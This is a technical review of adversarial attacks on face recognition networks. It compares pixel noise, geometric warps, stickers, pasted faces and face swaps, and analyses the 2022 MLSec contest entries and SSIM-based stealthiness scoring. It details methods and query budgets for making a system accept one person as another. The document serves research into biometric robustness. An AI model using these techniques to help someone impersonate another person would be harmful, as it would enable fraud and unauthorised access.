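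*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses the one-pixel shift as an argument against norms. Shifts and rotations can also fool networks. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) reproduces two small pictures from earlier work, one of a dog and one of a horse. Both look almost unchanged after a slight shift and rotation, but a network mistook the dog for a cat and the horse for a truck. At least 3,010 of the 3,072 values in each picture had changed, some by 0.87 or more.

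Face recognition is less vulnerable to shifts and rotations because alignment largely undoes them. But alignment can't undo a change in the proportions of the face, such as a mouth that sits closer to the nose.

### What SSIM rewards

SSIM was an attempt to measure similarity more as people see it. Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, compare the two pictures one small window at a time. For each window, let *μ* be the average value, *σ* the standard deviation, and *σ<sub>xy</sub>* the covariance, which is high when the two pictures are light and dark in the same places:

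$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1}{\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + C_1} \cdot \frac{2\sigma_{xy} + C_2}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + C_2}$$

The first fraction compares brightness, and the second compares contrast and pattern. The small constants *C*<sub>1</sub> and *C*<sub>2</sub> keep the fractions stable when a window is very dark or very smooth. They are usually 0.0001 and 0.0009 for pixel values between 0 and 1. The score for the whole picture is the average over all windows, and identical pictures score 1.

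Wang and colleagues altered a photograph of a boat in five ways that all produced the same squared error, and so the same L2 distance from the original. Brightening the photograph gave an SSIM of 0.99, and stretching its contrast gave 0.92. Speckled noise gave 0.77, blurring 0.71 and heavy JPEG compression 0.69. SSIM is therefore higher for changes that preserve the local pattern of light and dark.

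SSIM also tolerates noise much better in busy areas than in smooth ones. If random noise shifts each pixel of a greyscale picture up or down by eight levels, the second fraction in the SSIM formula is still 0.96 in hair with a standard deviation of 0.1 (on a 0-to-1 scale), but only 0.53 on smooth skin with a standard deviation of 0.01. This is why edges and textures suited the winners of the 2018 contest so well.

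The averaging matters even more for edits. If a pasted face fills a fifth of the picture and scores 0, while the rest scores 1, the average is about 0.8, well above the 0.5 that the 2022 contest required for stealthiness. Bunzel and Graner presume that this score was based on SSIM. They also tried morphs, using an image generator that blended the backgrounds along with the faces, and in initial tests the stealthiness never got above 0.5. The blended backgrounds lowered the score, even though the background has nothing to do with who is in the picture.

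Sharif and colleagues swapped the faces of the actors Judi Dench and Daniel Craig in a photograph and compared the result with the original. The SSIM was 0.95, roughly the minimum for the 2018 contest. Adding random noise to the original gave an SSIM of 0.87, so by this measure the image with a different person's face was closer to the original than a noisy copy was. The shifted and rotated horse scored 0.36.

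### Should norms define similarity?

Sharif and colleagues argue that a small norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two pictures to look alike. The shifted pictures show that it isn't necessary. To show that it isn't sufficient, they asked 399 people to label small pictures of digits (for L0) and objects (for L2 and L∞). Some participants saw the originals, some saw pictures altered to fool only a network, and others saw pictures altered by about the same amount to fool people too. The table gives the average share of correct labels.

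| Norm and size of change | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, 4% to 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞, 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The L0 result is very strong, since a few well-placed strokes turn one digit into another. The L∞ and L2 results depend on large limits. An L∞ change of 0.1 is about 25 levels, three times the usual 8. An L2 change of 6 over a picture with 3,072 values is about 28 levels per value if spread evenly. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that lower limits might be too small to fool people. Altering a face by eight levels per value seems unlikely to make it look like someone else, and their evidence doesn't show that it could.

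Gilmer and colleagues instead object that real attackers have little reason to stay within a norm bound. They looked for a real system in which an attacker would need an image indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling case. Nobody is watching when a thief uses a false face to unlock a stolen phone. Someone on a list of banned visitors has to get past guards who watch for odd behaviour, but any disguise that looks like an ordinary face will do, because the guards have no original to compare it with. Someone impersonating an authorised visitor would prefer a good prosthetic mask, which also fools the guards, to spectacles that fool only the software.

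*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest with no norm bound. Attackers could submit any picture of a bird or a bicycle, and they would win if every human judge agreed on which it was and the model confidently chose the other. A model could decline to answer, but it had to get at least 80% of a set of ordinary pictures right. Without a norm bound, people have to judge every submission, so the proposal capped each team at ten attacks a day. It also excluded ambiguous pictures, which for faces would rule out many of the most interesting cases, such as a morph or a half-transparent paste.

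The argument for norms is that they are exact, comparable and open to proof. Two laboratories that both use L∞ and 8/255 are testing against the same set of pictures. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, adds that norms let a tester reuse the original photograph's label without asking a judge, because a photograph of A still shows A after each value changes by a few levels. He concedes that some norms do this better than others, and gives examples in which L0, L1 (the sum of all the changes) and L2 place a different digit closer to the original than a noisy copy. Goodfellow is also an author of both *Motivating the Rules of the Game* and *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, so the two camps overlap. *Motivating the Rules of the Game* reports that he and his colleagues meant norm-bounded attacks as a toy problem and hoped that solutions would carry over to other attacks.

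Robustness figures are less comparable in practice than in principle because they depend on how hard the tester searched for attacks. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 defences that later work found to be less robust than first reported. The choice of norm is also partly convention. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) traces L∞ to the idea that digital devices ignore changes below a certain size, and calls it "a reasonable but arbitrary choice". Work on norms still continues, including *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026).

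A limit on an edit, such as "rotation within 40 degrees", is as exact as a norm bound, such as "within 8/255". The advantage of a small norm bound is that the right answer stays the same throughout the allowed set. A range for pasting doesn't ensure this, since one end of the opacity range shows person A and the other may show person B. Norms are therefore a sound basis for testing small pixel changes, but a poor general measure of whether two pictures look alike or show the same person.

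### Warped faces, a borderline case

Geometric warps share features with both meaningful edits and norm-bounded perturbations. In *Fast Geometrically-Perturbed Adversarial Faces*, Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues (2018) locate 68 landmarks on a face and move them slightly, and a smooth interpolation moves the surrounding skin with them. Like PGD, the method follows the gradient of the network's error, but with respect to the 136 landmark coordinates instead of the pixel values. It also penalises large movements.

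Free movement can distort a face badly, so a second version only moves or stretches whole units: the jaw, each eye with its eyebrow, the nose and the mouth. This leaves at most 20 numbers to choose. In white-box evasion tests on a network trained to name 10,575 people, the free version succeeded 99.86% of the time and the grouped version 99.96%. Both took about a quarter of a second or less per picture. An earlier method that moves every pixel separately succeeded 99.18% of the time and took 27 seconds. On a 160 by 160 picture, that method would have 51,200 numbers to choose, two thirds of the 76,800 for noise, so an edit can be meaningful even when it has many numbers to choose.

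These warps use gradients and add nothing from another person, as with noise. But like a pasted face, they can be large by any norm, and a viewer could describe them if they were strong enough to notice. Moving only the nose fooled the network 82.5% of the time in the free version, and moving only the jaw fooled it 12.5% of the time.

Dabouei and colleagues describe the results as natural but report no test with human viewers. The grouped version doesn't limit how far the features may move, on the theory that keeping each unit intact keeps the face realistic. It may, but a realistic face with a different nose and wider-set eyes could be someone else's. The researchers themselves say the attack is strong because these proportions carry much of the information that identifies a person.

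## What happens when part of another face is pasted in?

Unlike warping, which rearranges the features a face already has, pasting adds features from another person's face. The attacker has to choose where to place them and how to blend them in.

### Computing the picture

For a single pixel at location *u*, the pasting formula, with source image *x*, target's photograph *t* and mask *m*, becomes:

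$$x'(u) = (1 - m(q))\,x(u) + m(q)\,t(q), \qquad q = c + S^{-1}\,\mathrm{Rot}_{-\varphi}(u - p)$$

The second part finds the point *q* in the target's photograph that lands on *u*. The centre of the pasted face moves from *c* in the target's photograph to *p* in the source image. *S* stretches the face horizontally and vertically, and *φ* is the angle of rotation. To fill in a pixel, the software undoes the shift, then the rotation, then the stretch. With no rotation and a horizontal scale of 150%, a pixel 60 places to the right of *p* takes its colour from the point 40 places to the right of *c*. If the mask there is 0.75, the source value 0.2 and the target value 0.6, the new value is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.5.

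The horizontal and vertical scales are separate, so the pasted face can be distorted as well as enlarged. Bunzel and Graner allowed a face to become up to three times as tall, relative to its width, as in the photograph. They also let about half of the pasted face extend past the edge of the picture.

Their hand-made masks used a bias *b* (between 0 and 1) and a slope *w* (between 5 and 40) to convert the shade *M* of the drawn mask into an opacity. With *b* at 0.5, a slope of 5 gives an opacity of 62% where *M* is 0.6 and 38% where it is 0.4, so the pasted face is translucent and fades out gradually. A slope of 40 gives 98% and 2% for the same shades, which is close to a cut-out. Raising *b* to 1 limits the opacity to 50% everywhere on the pasted face.

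A network called BiSeNet produced the automatic masks, which contained only zeros and ones before blurring. Blurring softens the outline and reaches further into the face as it gets stronger, but the centre stays almost opaque unless the face is small compared with the blur. This version therefore offered much less control over opacity than the hand-made one.

### Choosing the next picture to try

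According to Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, Bayesian optimisation suits problems with at most about 20 inputs and a limit of a few hundred evaluations, so Bunzel and Graner's seven settings and 200 queries were well within its range. Their search tried to maximise this score:

$$J = \text{confidence} + \min(0.5,\ \text{stealthiness})$$

It works as follows:

1. Send a first batch of pictures, often with random settings, and record the score of each.
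2. Fit a Gaussian process to the results. This is a statistical model which assumes that similar settings give similar scores. For any untried settings, it gives a predicted score *μ* and a standard deviation *σ*, which is small near pictures already tried and larger further away.
3. Use an acquisition function to rate how useful it would be to try each combination of settings, and pick the best.
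4. Send that picture, add its score to the data and return to step 2, until the queries run out.

Bunzel and Graner don't name their acquisition function, but the most common is expected improvement, the average amount by which a new picture would beat the best score so far. *Bayesian Optimisation* (2025) gives the formula, which in the present notation is

$$\mathrm{EI} = (\mu - J_{\text{best}})\,\Phi(z) + \sigma\,\phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu - J_{\text{best}}}{\sigma}$$

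Here *φ* is the height of the standard bell curve at *z*, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of *z*. Suppose the best score so far is 1.40. One candidate has a predicted score of 1.42 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and its expected improvement is 0.020. Another has a predicted score of 1.35 with a standard deviation of 0.12, and its expected improvement is 0.027. The search would try the second one, because its score is more uncertain and could turn out much better.

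Because the score caps stealthiness, the search gains nothing by making a picture more similar than the contest required. But a picture that fails the contest's minimum stealthiness of 0.5 can still outscore one that meets it. A picture with a confidence of 0.99 and a stealthiness of 0.45 scores 1.44, while a valid one with 0.90 and 0.50 scores 1.40. An attacker using this score therefore has to check separately that the highest-scoring picture meets the minimum.

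### What each setting did

Position had by far the largest effect on both confidence and stealthiness. Putting B's face over A's, which hides most of what identifies A, raised the confidence considerably but also pushed some pictures below the stealthiness limit. Placing it at the edge of A's face or of the whole picture avoided this problem and still gave high confidence.

The pasted face's scale had no correlation with confidence between 60% and 180%. This is surprising, because a face at 180% in both directions covers nine times the area of one at 60%. A large, steady advantage for bigger faces would have shown up as a correlation, though a peak in the middle of the range could have been missed. Bigger faces did lower stealthiness, because they covered more of the source image.

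Rotation had a small effect. The mean confidence over queries was 0.95 near zero rotation and 0.88 near 40 degrees in either direction. In the final runs, the optimiser chose 150 of every 200 queries. Since it favours promising combinations, the upright faces may also have been in better positions than the tilted ones. Measuring the effect of rotation alone would require rotating the pasted face while keeping everything else fixed.

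Bunzel and Graner don't report the effect of opacity separately. Their closest comparison is between hand-made and automatic masks, which differ in shape as well as opacity. The first success took an average of 7.7 queries with hand-made masks and 9.5 with automatic ones. After 200 queries, the two were practically equal in confidence.

Both averages are far below 50, the size of the first batch in the final runs. If they come from those runs, most first successes would have happened before the optimiser had chosen anything. Random placement would usually have been enough to fool the model, and the optimiser would mainly have raised the confidence afterwards. If every random picture had the same chance of success, that chance would be about 13% for an average of 7.7 queries and about 11% for 9.5.

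*A Concise Analysis of Pasting Attacks and their Impact on Image Classification* (Bunzel and Graner, 2023) extended the attack to two other models. On average, it took 4.6 queries to succeed on a FaceNet model and 1.8 on a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of objects and animals. Because random placement takes so few queries and needs no score to guide it, an attacker could try a handful of pasted pictures even against a login that returns only "accept" or "reject", though the login's threshold would be harder to pass than the contest's ten-way choice. Bunzel and Graner's 2022 paper left systems that return only a label for future work.

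### Did the system read the wrong face or a mixed one?

These results could mean that the detector cropped B's face instead of A's, or that the network received a mixture of the two and gave it an embedding closer to B's. A rule for handling pictures with two faces could prevent the first error but not the second.

Several findings support the detector explanation. Software that crops a face also resizes it to a standard size, which would explain why scale didn't affect confidence. If the system also aligns faces, it would turn a tilted one upright and so reduce the effect of rotation. The best evidence is that confidence stayed high when B's face was pasted at the edge of the picture. A tight crop around A's face would contain little or nothing of a face pasted in the corner, so the network probably received B's face in at least some cases.

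But when B's features lie directly over A's, the detector can find only one face. The crop is likely to include A's hair, jaw or skin around B's eyes and mouth, so the network receives a mixture of the two faces. Both things probably happened, at different positions. The strong effect of position doesn't distinguish between them, because covering A's face leaves the detector no competing face to find and also removes A's features from the crop.

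Someone with access to the whole system could find out directly:

- The simplest check is to save the box that the detector draws and measure how much of it overlaps with the pasted face and how much with A's.
- A second test is to keep the crop from the unaltered photograph, as Croft and colleagues did in most of their tests of noise. If a face pasted in the corner stops working, the detector was responsible. If a face pasted over A's still works, the embedding must have moved.
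- A third is to fix the position and raise the opacity in small steps, recording the box and the similarity to both people. A switch between faces would appear as a jump in the box. If the box stays still while the similarity to B rises, the change is in the embedding.

Anyone can run these tests on an open model such as FaceNet. The ImageNet result suggests that the effect of pasting doesn't depend on a detector's mistake, since ordinary ImageNet classifiers process the whole image. But a photograph of two objects may have two correct labels, so the result is weak evidence of how a network handles a mixture of two faces.

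### Moving a sticker that shows nobody

Stickers provide cleaner evidence that the embedding can move, because there is no second person's face for the system to crop. *Adversarial Sticker* (Wei, Guo and Yu, 2021) used ordinary decorative stickers and changed only their position and rotation. It used the same compositing equation, but with a fixed pattern and a mask of zeros and ones. The stickers couldn't cover the eyes or mouth, and an attack counted only if the face still passed face detection and a liveness check and the system then named the wrong person.

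Wei and colleagues took 1,000 photographs from each of two public collections, LFW and CelebA, and tried one sticker at every permitted position against FaceNet. Among the faces where an attack was possible, the successful positions formed clusters in 96.5% of those from LFW and 97.8% of those from CelebA, so positions next to a successful one probably work too. More than half of the faces had a single cluster.

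Their search method uses this. It starts with 120 random placements and improves them over up to 30 rounds by combining good placements and checking placements close to the best ones. On FaceNet, their method achieved evasion for 76.3% of LFW faces, compared with 29.0% for the standard version (differential evolution). The table shows the results for one sticker on LFW and the success rate from trying every position at 30 angles.

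| Network | Evasion | Queries | Evasion, all placements | Impersonation | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 76.3% | 478 | 79.5% | 50.0% | 715 |
| SphereFace | 64.1% | 629 | 67.3% | 31.0% | 870 |
| CosFace | 69.8% | 484 | 73.9% | 45.9% | 658 |

The exhaustive search took more than 11,000 queries and gained only three or four percentage points. On a fifth to a third of the faces, no tested placement of this sticker worked. The impersonation rates also make the attack look stronger than it is, because the target was always the person the network already ranked second for that face. By contrast, Bunzel and Graner had to make A pass for each of nine other people, including ones who looked nothing like A. A sticker can move an embedding away from A's, but the attacker has little control over whose embedding it ends up near.

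The type of system also made a difference. The table covers networks with a classifier on top. When Wei and colleagues instead had FaceNet name the person with the nearest embedding, the evasion rate for the same sticker fell from 76.3% to 43.7% on LFW, but only from 81.8% to 75.4% on CelebA. On a commercial service, the best rates for any sticker were 46.2% for evasion and 40.3% for impersonation. These tests always took the closest person as the answer, so impersonation would be harder against a system that can report no match.

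Successful sticker placements were spread somewhat unevenly over the face. Between 24% and 29% of them were between the eyebrows, depending on the sticker, and 11% to 15% were on the chin. Since the space between the eyebrows is small, it must have had many more successful placements per square centimetre than the cheeks or forehead.

Attacks that rely on a sticker's placement also work fairly well when moved from a computer to a real face, because they don't depend on exact colours. Wei and colleagues filmed people turning their heads while wearing stickers. For the nine people whose results they list, FaceNet failed on 92.9% to 98.5% of the frames if the search for a placement had modelled how the sticker would bend around the face, and on 48.3% to 59.8% if it hadn't.

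*Semantic Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition through Significant Attributes* (2023), which promotes a rival attack, reports a much lower figure, at most 17% for the sticker and face-mask attacks in its black-box comparison. The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict, because Wei and colleagues tuned each placement on the network under attack, and a sticker placed using one network may well fail on another.

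### Building a face from parts

Pasting in B's face requires a photograph of B. An attacker without one might try to assemble a likeness from stock parts, guided by the system's score. Mansourifar and Shi (2020), in *Vulnerability of Face Recognition Systems Against Composite Face Reconstruction Attack*, did this with the online service Betaface. They wanted to reveal what a person in the system's database looks like, so they had no source image to preserve.

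The parts came from a free program for making police-style portraits: one head, 100 pairs of eyes, 73 mouths, 34 noses, 50 pairs of eyebrows, 25 hairstyles, 10 pairs of glasses and 10 moustaches. Using one of each gives about 31 billion faces. A random search replaces parts and keeps the changes that raise the score. Rounding the score is a known defence against reconstruction by gradients because it hides the effect of tiny changes. It hinders this search much less, since a different nose can change even the rounded score.

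Mansourifar and Shi show that even crude composites could retrieve real faces with high confidence, but their evidence that the composites resembled the targets is weak. They compared three composites with their targets on 17 traits, such as baldness, glasses and age, and found that 12, 9 and 15 of the traits agreed. Betaface, the system under attack, judged the traits. Many of the traits were also absent from most of the faces, so even different people would often agree on them. In the published tables, the third composite agrees with the first target on 15 traits, as many as with its own target, while the composite made for the first target agrees with it on only 12. We therefore can't tell from the traits whether the search found the right person.

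Their tests of face detection are more useful for understanding pasting. Composites usually received lower detection scores than real faces, and in the published examples they tended to rank at or near the bottom of a group of seven. If a detector keeps only the face with the highest score, it might discard a crude collage in the corner of a photograph and keep the real face beside it. B's face cut from a photograph has natural texture and shading, so it should score higher than a collage, although it might not if it is very transparent or badly cropped.

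### Starting with a patch and shrinking the change

An attacker can also use pasting as the first step in making a norm-bounded perturbation. The Boundary Attack, which queries the model and needs only the predicted label, starts with a picture that already has the wrong label and moves it towards the source image in small random steps, keeping a step only if the label doesn't change. It usually starts from a complete photograph of the target class, which is so far from the source image that the attack needs thousands of queries to get close.

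*Copy and Paste* (Diehl, Brunner and Knoll, 2019) starts the Boundary Attack much nearer to the source image by pasting a patch into it. A substitute model identifies the pixels in images of the target class that matter most to the label, and smoothing turns these into connected patches. The method makes 50 images with patches of random size and position, sorts them by L2 distance from the source image, and queries the attacked model in that order until one gets the target label. It usually found one within ten tries. The Boundary Attack then changes only the region of the patch, so it has far fewer values to adjust than the 268,203 in the whole image.

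They tested this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with randomly chosen target classes. Success meant getting the target label with an L2 change below 25.89.

| Starting point | Success within 500 queries | Success within 5,000 | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest photograph of the target class | 4% | 46% | 5,485 |
| Pasted patch | 29% | 75% | 1,541 |
| Pasted patch, attack tuned for it | 32% | 86% | 1,028 |

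Some of the pasted pictures were within the limit before the attack had reduced anything. One with a patch of a garter snake succeeded on the first query. An L2 limit of 25.89 allows every value in the picture to change by 0.05, or a sixteenth of the values to change by 0.2, so a small opaque patch whose colours roughly match the background can satisfy the limit and still be easy to see.

Diehl and colleagues took this as a criticism of their benchmark and argued that a picture which visibly contains both a car and a dog shouldn't count as adversarial. They did not test faces. The method could presumably start with B's eyes and mouth on A's face and fade them until a viewer saw only A, which would turn the meaningful edit into a norm-bounded perturbation. The attack would succeed only if the network still matched the face to B rather than A after the visible resemblance had gone, and the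 ImageNet results don't show whether it would.

### Newer models

There seems to be no published test of digital pasting on face recognition models from 2025 or 2026, so the query counts above are results for 2022 and 2023. Work on placement has continued outside face recognition. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) looks for places where the same plain black or white stickers mislead a recogniser on many traffic signs.

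The closest recent work on faces is *Ghost Attack* (2026), which uses a semi-transparent reflecting surface to lay an image of the target's face over the attacker's. If the surface reflects a fraction *r* of the light and lets the rest through, an idealised camera records (1 − *r*) times the attacker's face plus *r* times the target's. This is the compositing equation with the same opacity everywhere. *Ghost Attack* reports high success rates on five open-source models, and also reports that the attack can get past software designed to catch morphs and physical fakes. Because the two faces overlap, the crop should contain both, so a mixed embedding is a more likely explanation for the attack's success than the system choosing the wrong face.

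## Which kind of attack did better against the same system?

The 2022 MLSec contest let entrants try any kind of attack on one face recognition system. Pasting attacks came first and third, and noise attacks came second and fourth. These categories overlap, because the winner also used noise and the runner-up may have combined two faces. All four scored above 89.98 out of 90, which is good evidence that both kinds of attack can work but doesn't help much in judging which is stronger.

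### The rules

The face track ran from 12 August to 23 September 2022. Adversa AI's rules describe a fictional internet company that wants people to log in with their faces instead of passwords. The company's security team has attacked its own model, applied "some hardening techniques" and invited outsiders to try again. Depending on the techniques used, the model may have been more resistant to one kind of attack from the start. Adversarial training, for example, adds attack noise to the training pictures, which makes a network harder to fool with noise but wouldn't necessarily help against a pasted face.

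CUJO AI describes stealthiness as the structural similarity between the altered image and the source image, which supports Bunzel and Graner's guess that stealthiness was based on SSIM.

The organisers gave different accounts of what stealthiness was for. CUJO AI's *Call for Contestants to Compete* (2022) promised points only if the altered face "looks identical to the original face". Adversa AI's rules repeated this promise but set a much weaker test, under which a picture needed a stealthiness of only 0.5 to succeed. Higher stealthiness would break ties in confidence. After the contest, CUJO AI wrote that only confidence had counted on the scoreboard and that stealthiness was included for information.

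The tie-break didn't affect the leading entries, since no two had the same confidence. The minimum of 0.5 mattered more, because without it a contestant could have submitted B's own photograph as the "altered" picture of A. The leading entries all averaged more than 0.5, so the contestants probably treated the minimum as binding, although an average above 0.5 doesn't mean that every picture met it.

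### The entries

The totals below come from the review of the contest by Adversa AI, and the averages are those totals divided by 90. The review doesn't cover the fifth-place entry.

| Place | Entrant | Method | Total confidence | Average shortfall from 1 | Total stealthiness | Average stealthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Meinke | Pasting, then Square Attack | 89.999912 | 0.000001 | 54.267957 | 0.603 |
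| 2 | Zhao | Noise computed on several substitute models | 89.999494 | 0.000006 | 48.719501 | 0.541 |
| 3 | Bunzel and Graner | Pasting | 89.998329 | 0.000019 | 57.685751 | 0.641 |
| 4 | Rony | Noise computed on a substitute model | 89.984533 | 0.000172 | 61.053852 | 0.678 |
| 6 | Reeves | Face swap, blended with the original | 89.029803 | 0.010780 | 52.793099 | 0.587 |

Alexander Meinke began by pasting part of the target's photograph into the source image. The system accepted the result only after further optimisation. He then ran Square Attack, which changes random squares of pixels within a budget, on top of the pasted picture. He looked for a budget large enough to raise the confidence without reducing stealthiness too much. He put the gain at 0.0005%, for several hours of work. If that is a percentage of his total score, it comes to about 0.00045 points, and his lead over Zhe Zhao's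 team was 0.00042. The added noise was therefore probably enough to win him the contest, although pasting supplied almost all of his score.

Zhao's team used PGD or the closely related basic iterative method on an ensemble of substitute models, with several refinements to help the noise transfer. Adversa AI mentions only noise in describing this entry, but it also calls Jérôme Rony the only participant who didn't try to combine two images, which implies that Zhao's team did so at some stage. Their average stealthiness of 0.541 is the lowest in the table, below even the two pasting entries. Either a blend of two faces or strong noise could explain that, since a team that knew only confidence counted had good reason to give up as much stealthiness as it could. Rony's entry is therefore the only one in the table that is clearly a pure perturbation.

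Ryan Reeves had been working on his own face swap method before the contest, but it had little effect on the model. Adversa AI attributes this to the hardening. Reeves switched to SimSwap, a published face-swapping network, and collected hundreds of celebrity headshots from the web to find the ones that gave the highest confidence. He then blended the swapped pictures with the originals.

If the ten probabilities for each picture add up to 1, the model identified the target in at least 89 of Reeves's 90 pictures, even though his total looks much worse than the others. A target that isn't ranked first can have a confidence of at most 0.5, so two failures would have lowered his total by at least a full point, and he lost only 0.97.

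### How many queries each attack took

The organisers didn't count queries in the results. According to CUJO AI, the winner of the face track made the most queries. Rony made the fewest, which Adversa AI puts at a few hundred for the whole contest, or a handful per picture. Zhao's team made the second fewest.

Bunzel and Graner spent about 200 queries on each pair, or 18,000 for all 90. Their final entry combined the best results from hand-made and automatic masks, so the total was probably about 36,000. But most of those queries improved pictures that already fooled the model. At their average of 7.7 queries to a first success, fooling the model on all 90 pairs would take about 700. (The review calls 7.7 a minimum, but Bunzel and Graner's 2023 paper gives it as an average.) By this measure, simple pasting needed perhaps a few times as many queries as the few hundred for Rony's noise, a much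 smaller gap than the 36,000 total suggests.

Rony also did work that the query count leaves out. He computed his noise on a substitute model, where he could try as often as he liked without the attacked system recording it. Someone who pastes faces doesn't need a substitute, but has to learn from the real system which placements work.

### Why one transfer attack failed and another worked

In Bunzel and Graner's PGD transfer attack, the model's confidence in the target averaged 0.0037 and reached at most 0.22. An even split over ten names would have given the target 0.1, so the model was typically confident that the picture showed someone else, presumably A. At that average, a full set of 90 pictures would score 0.33 points. Rony scored 89.98 against the same system, also using noise from a substitute model.

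The best-documented difference between the two attacks is how they handled the crop. Bunzel and Graner computed their noise for a single one, while Rony told Adversa AI that he averaged the "confidence constraint" over "a bunch of patches". One way to write his constraint is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_B\big(r_k(x')\big) \ge \tau$$

where *r<sub>k</sub>* cuts out the *k*-th patch and resizes it for the network, *p<sub>B</sub>* is the substitute's confidence that the patch shows B, and *τ* is the required average.

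Averaging can change which way the attack moves a pixel. Suppose brightening one pixel raises B's score by 3 units in the first crop but lowers it by 2 units in each of two others. An attack computed on the first crop alone would brighten the pixel. The average effect over the three crops is −1/3 of a unit, so Rony's attack would darken it.

Adversa AI had already used a similar idea in its own attack, which calculated noise with "a random face detection frame". In its demonstration, the face search engine PimEyes mistook a man for Elon Musk, but one example is not enough to establish a success rate.

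Later tests by Croft and colleagues with different face detectors suggest that the crop can explain much of the gap. But Rony and the Fraunhofer pair, Bunzel and Graner, may also have used different substitute models, budgets and numbers of steps. Zhou and colleagues later improved transfer by varying the substitute's parameters, so the choice of substitute could matter too. Whatever the causes, the failed attempt is weak evidence that pasting works better than noise, because the pasting attack had been tuned by its inventors, while the noise attack was a basic one that made no allowance for an unknown crop.

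Rony's phrase "confidence constraint" may also explain why his entry had the highest stealthiness of the five but lower confidence than the three above it. The phrase suggests that he looked for the smallest change that reached a fixed confidence, whereas PGD fixes the size of the change and raises the confidence as high as it can. An attack of Rony's type isn't designed to raise confidence from 0.9998 to 0.999999. When he later tried to raise his confidence score, he found he would have to redesign the algorithm.

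### A face in the corner counts as stealthy

Because SSIM averages over the whole picture, a pasted face could get a stealthiness near 1.0 while being obvious to anyone who looked. If the pasted face covers a share *a* of the picture, and the windows inside it have an average score of *s*, then

$$\text{stealthiness} \approx 1 - a(1 - s)$$

A pasted face that covers 5% of the picture, with an *s* of 0.2, has a stealthiness of 0.96. If half of the face extends past the edge of the picture, as Bunzel and Graner allowed, the stealthiness rises to 0.98. At the same *s*, the face would have to cover more than 62.5% of the picture for its stealthiness to fall below the contest's minimum.

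Noise scores worse because it usually covers the whole picture. Random noise of eight levels per pixel scores about 0.96 in hair and 0.53 on smooth skin. A photograph that is one third busy texture and two thirds smooth would therefore average about 0.67, close to Rony's 0.678. We can't tell from this how strong Rony's noise was, but his low score is compatible with an ordinary perturbation budget. A viewer might overlook that noise and would certainly see a second face in the corner, yet the picture with the second face would score about 0.3 higher.

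Adversa AI singles out Rony's entry for the best stealthiness, and his score is more impressive because the measure penalises noise. But the others weren't competing on stealthiness. Bunzel and Graner's search didn't reward stealthiness above 0.5, so their average of 0.641 was a by-product. They could probably have beaten Rony's 0.678 by keeping every pasted face near the edge.

Meinke suggested that a future contest should make more use of stealthiness, and CUJO AI agreed. With this score, that would mostly encourage contestants to add a second face in a corner of the image. A useful version would need human judges, or at least separate checks on the face and on whether a second one has appeared.

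### Why the ranking means little

Meinke's average shortfall was about 175 times smaller than Rony's, which sounds decisive. But confidence is a poor guide to similarity when it is so close to 1. Many face networks multiply cosine similarities by a fixed factor, often 64, before converting them to probabilities during training. If the contest model did the same when it answered, the confidence for B would be

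$$p_B = \frac{e^{64 S_B}}{\sum_{j=1}^{10} e^{64 S_j}}$$

where *S<sub>j</sub>* is the picture's similarity to celebrity *j*. Suppose a picture has a similarity of 0.05 to each of the other nine celebrities. A similarity of 0.22 to B would then be enough for a confidence of 0.9998, about Rony's average, and 0.30 would be enough for 0.999999, about Meinke's. City Sentinel, with its threshold of 0.35, would reject both pictures. The contest model may have computed its confidence differently, so these similarities are only an illustration.

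With only ten people, the sample is also smaller than it looks. Each celebrity is the source in nine pairs and the target in another nine, so one unusual face affects 18 of the 90 pictures. According to Biometric Update's *Def Con contest pits hackers against facial recognition systems*, the organisers had trained the model to recognise these ten people. If the training pictures included the photographs given to contestants, pasting had an advantage, because a contestant could copy B's features from a picture used in training. An attacker with a different photograph of B might do worse.

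Unlimited queries also affected the ranking. The top three entries were within 0.002 points of one another, and contestants could gain that much by refining pictures that already fooled the model. Under a limit of five or ten queries per picture, Meinke would have had little chance to use Square Attack, and Rony might well have ranked above all the pasting entries.

Adversa AI concluded that adversarial noise gave the best overall results, judged by stealthiness and efficiency combined. Rony led on stealthiness and needed few queries, but most of his rivals weren't trying to do well on either. The stronger finding is that the hardened model had no effective protection against either kind of attack, since both worked on all 90 pairs.

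The attacks differed more clearly in the expertise they required. Rony combined methods from several of his own research papers, and Bunzel and Graner's simpler noise attack failed completely. But their pasting attack takes only a few lines of code, according to their 2023 paper.

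## Can a face swap fool a celebrity recognition service?

Ryan Reeves's contest entry used a face-swapping network called SimSwap, and the face recognition model identified at least 89 of his 90 pictures as the target. But that model had only ten possible answers. A commercial celebrity recognition service covers thousands of people, and some services can also return no name.

### How a swap carries an identity

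In a network like SimSwap, a pretrained face recogniser turns the target's photograph into an embedding, and another part of the network extracts the pose, expression and lighting of the source image. A generator then draws a face that combines the embedding with these attributes.

While training the generator, engineers penalise it when the result doesn't match the target. Call the generator *G*, the source image *x*, the target's photograph *t* and the recogniser *f*. With *S* for cosine similarity, the identity part of the penalty is

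$$L_{\text{id}} = 1 - S\big(f(G(x, f(t))),\, f(t)\big)$$

A swapped face with a similarity of 0.6 to the target receives a penalty of 0.4, and a perfect match receives none. Other penalties apply when the face looks artificial or loses the pose and expression of the source image.

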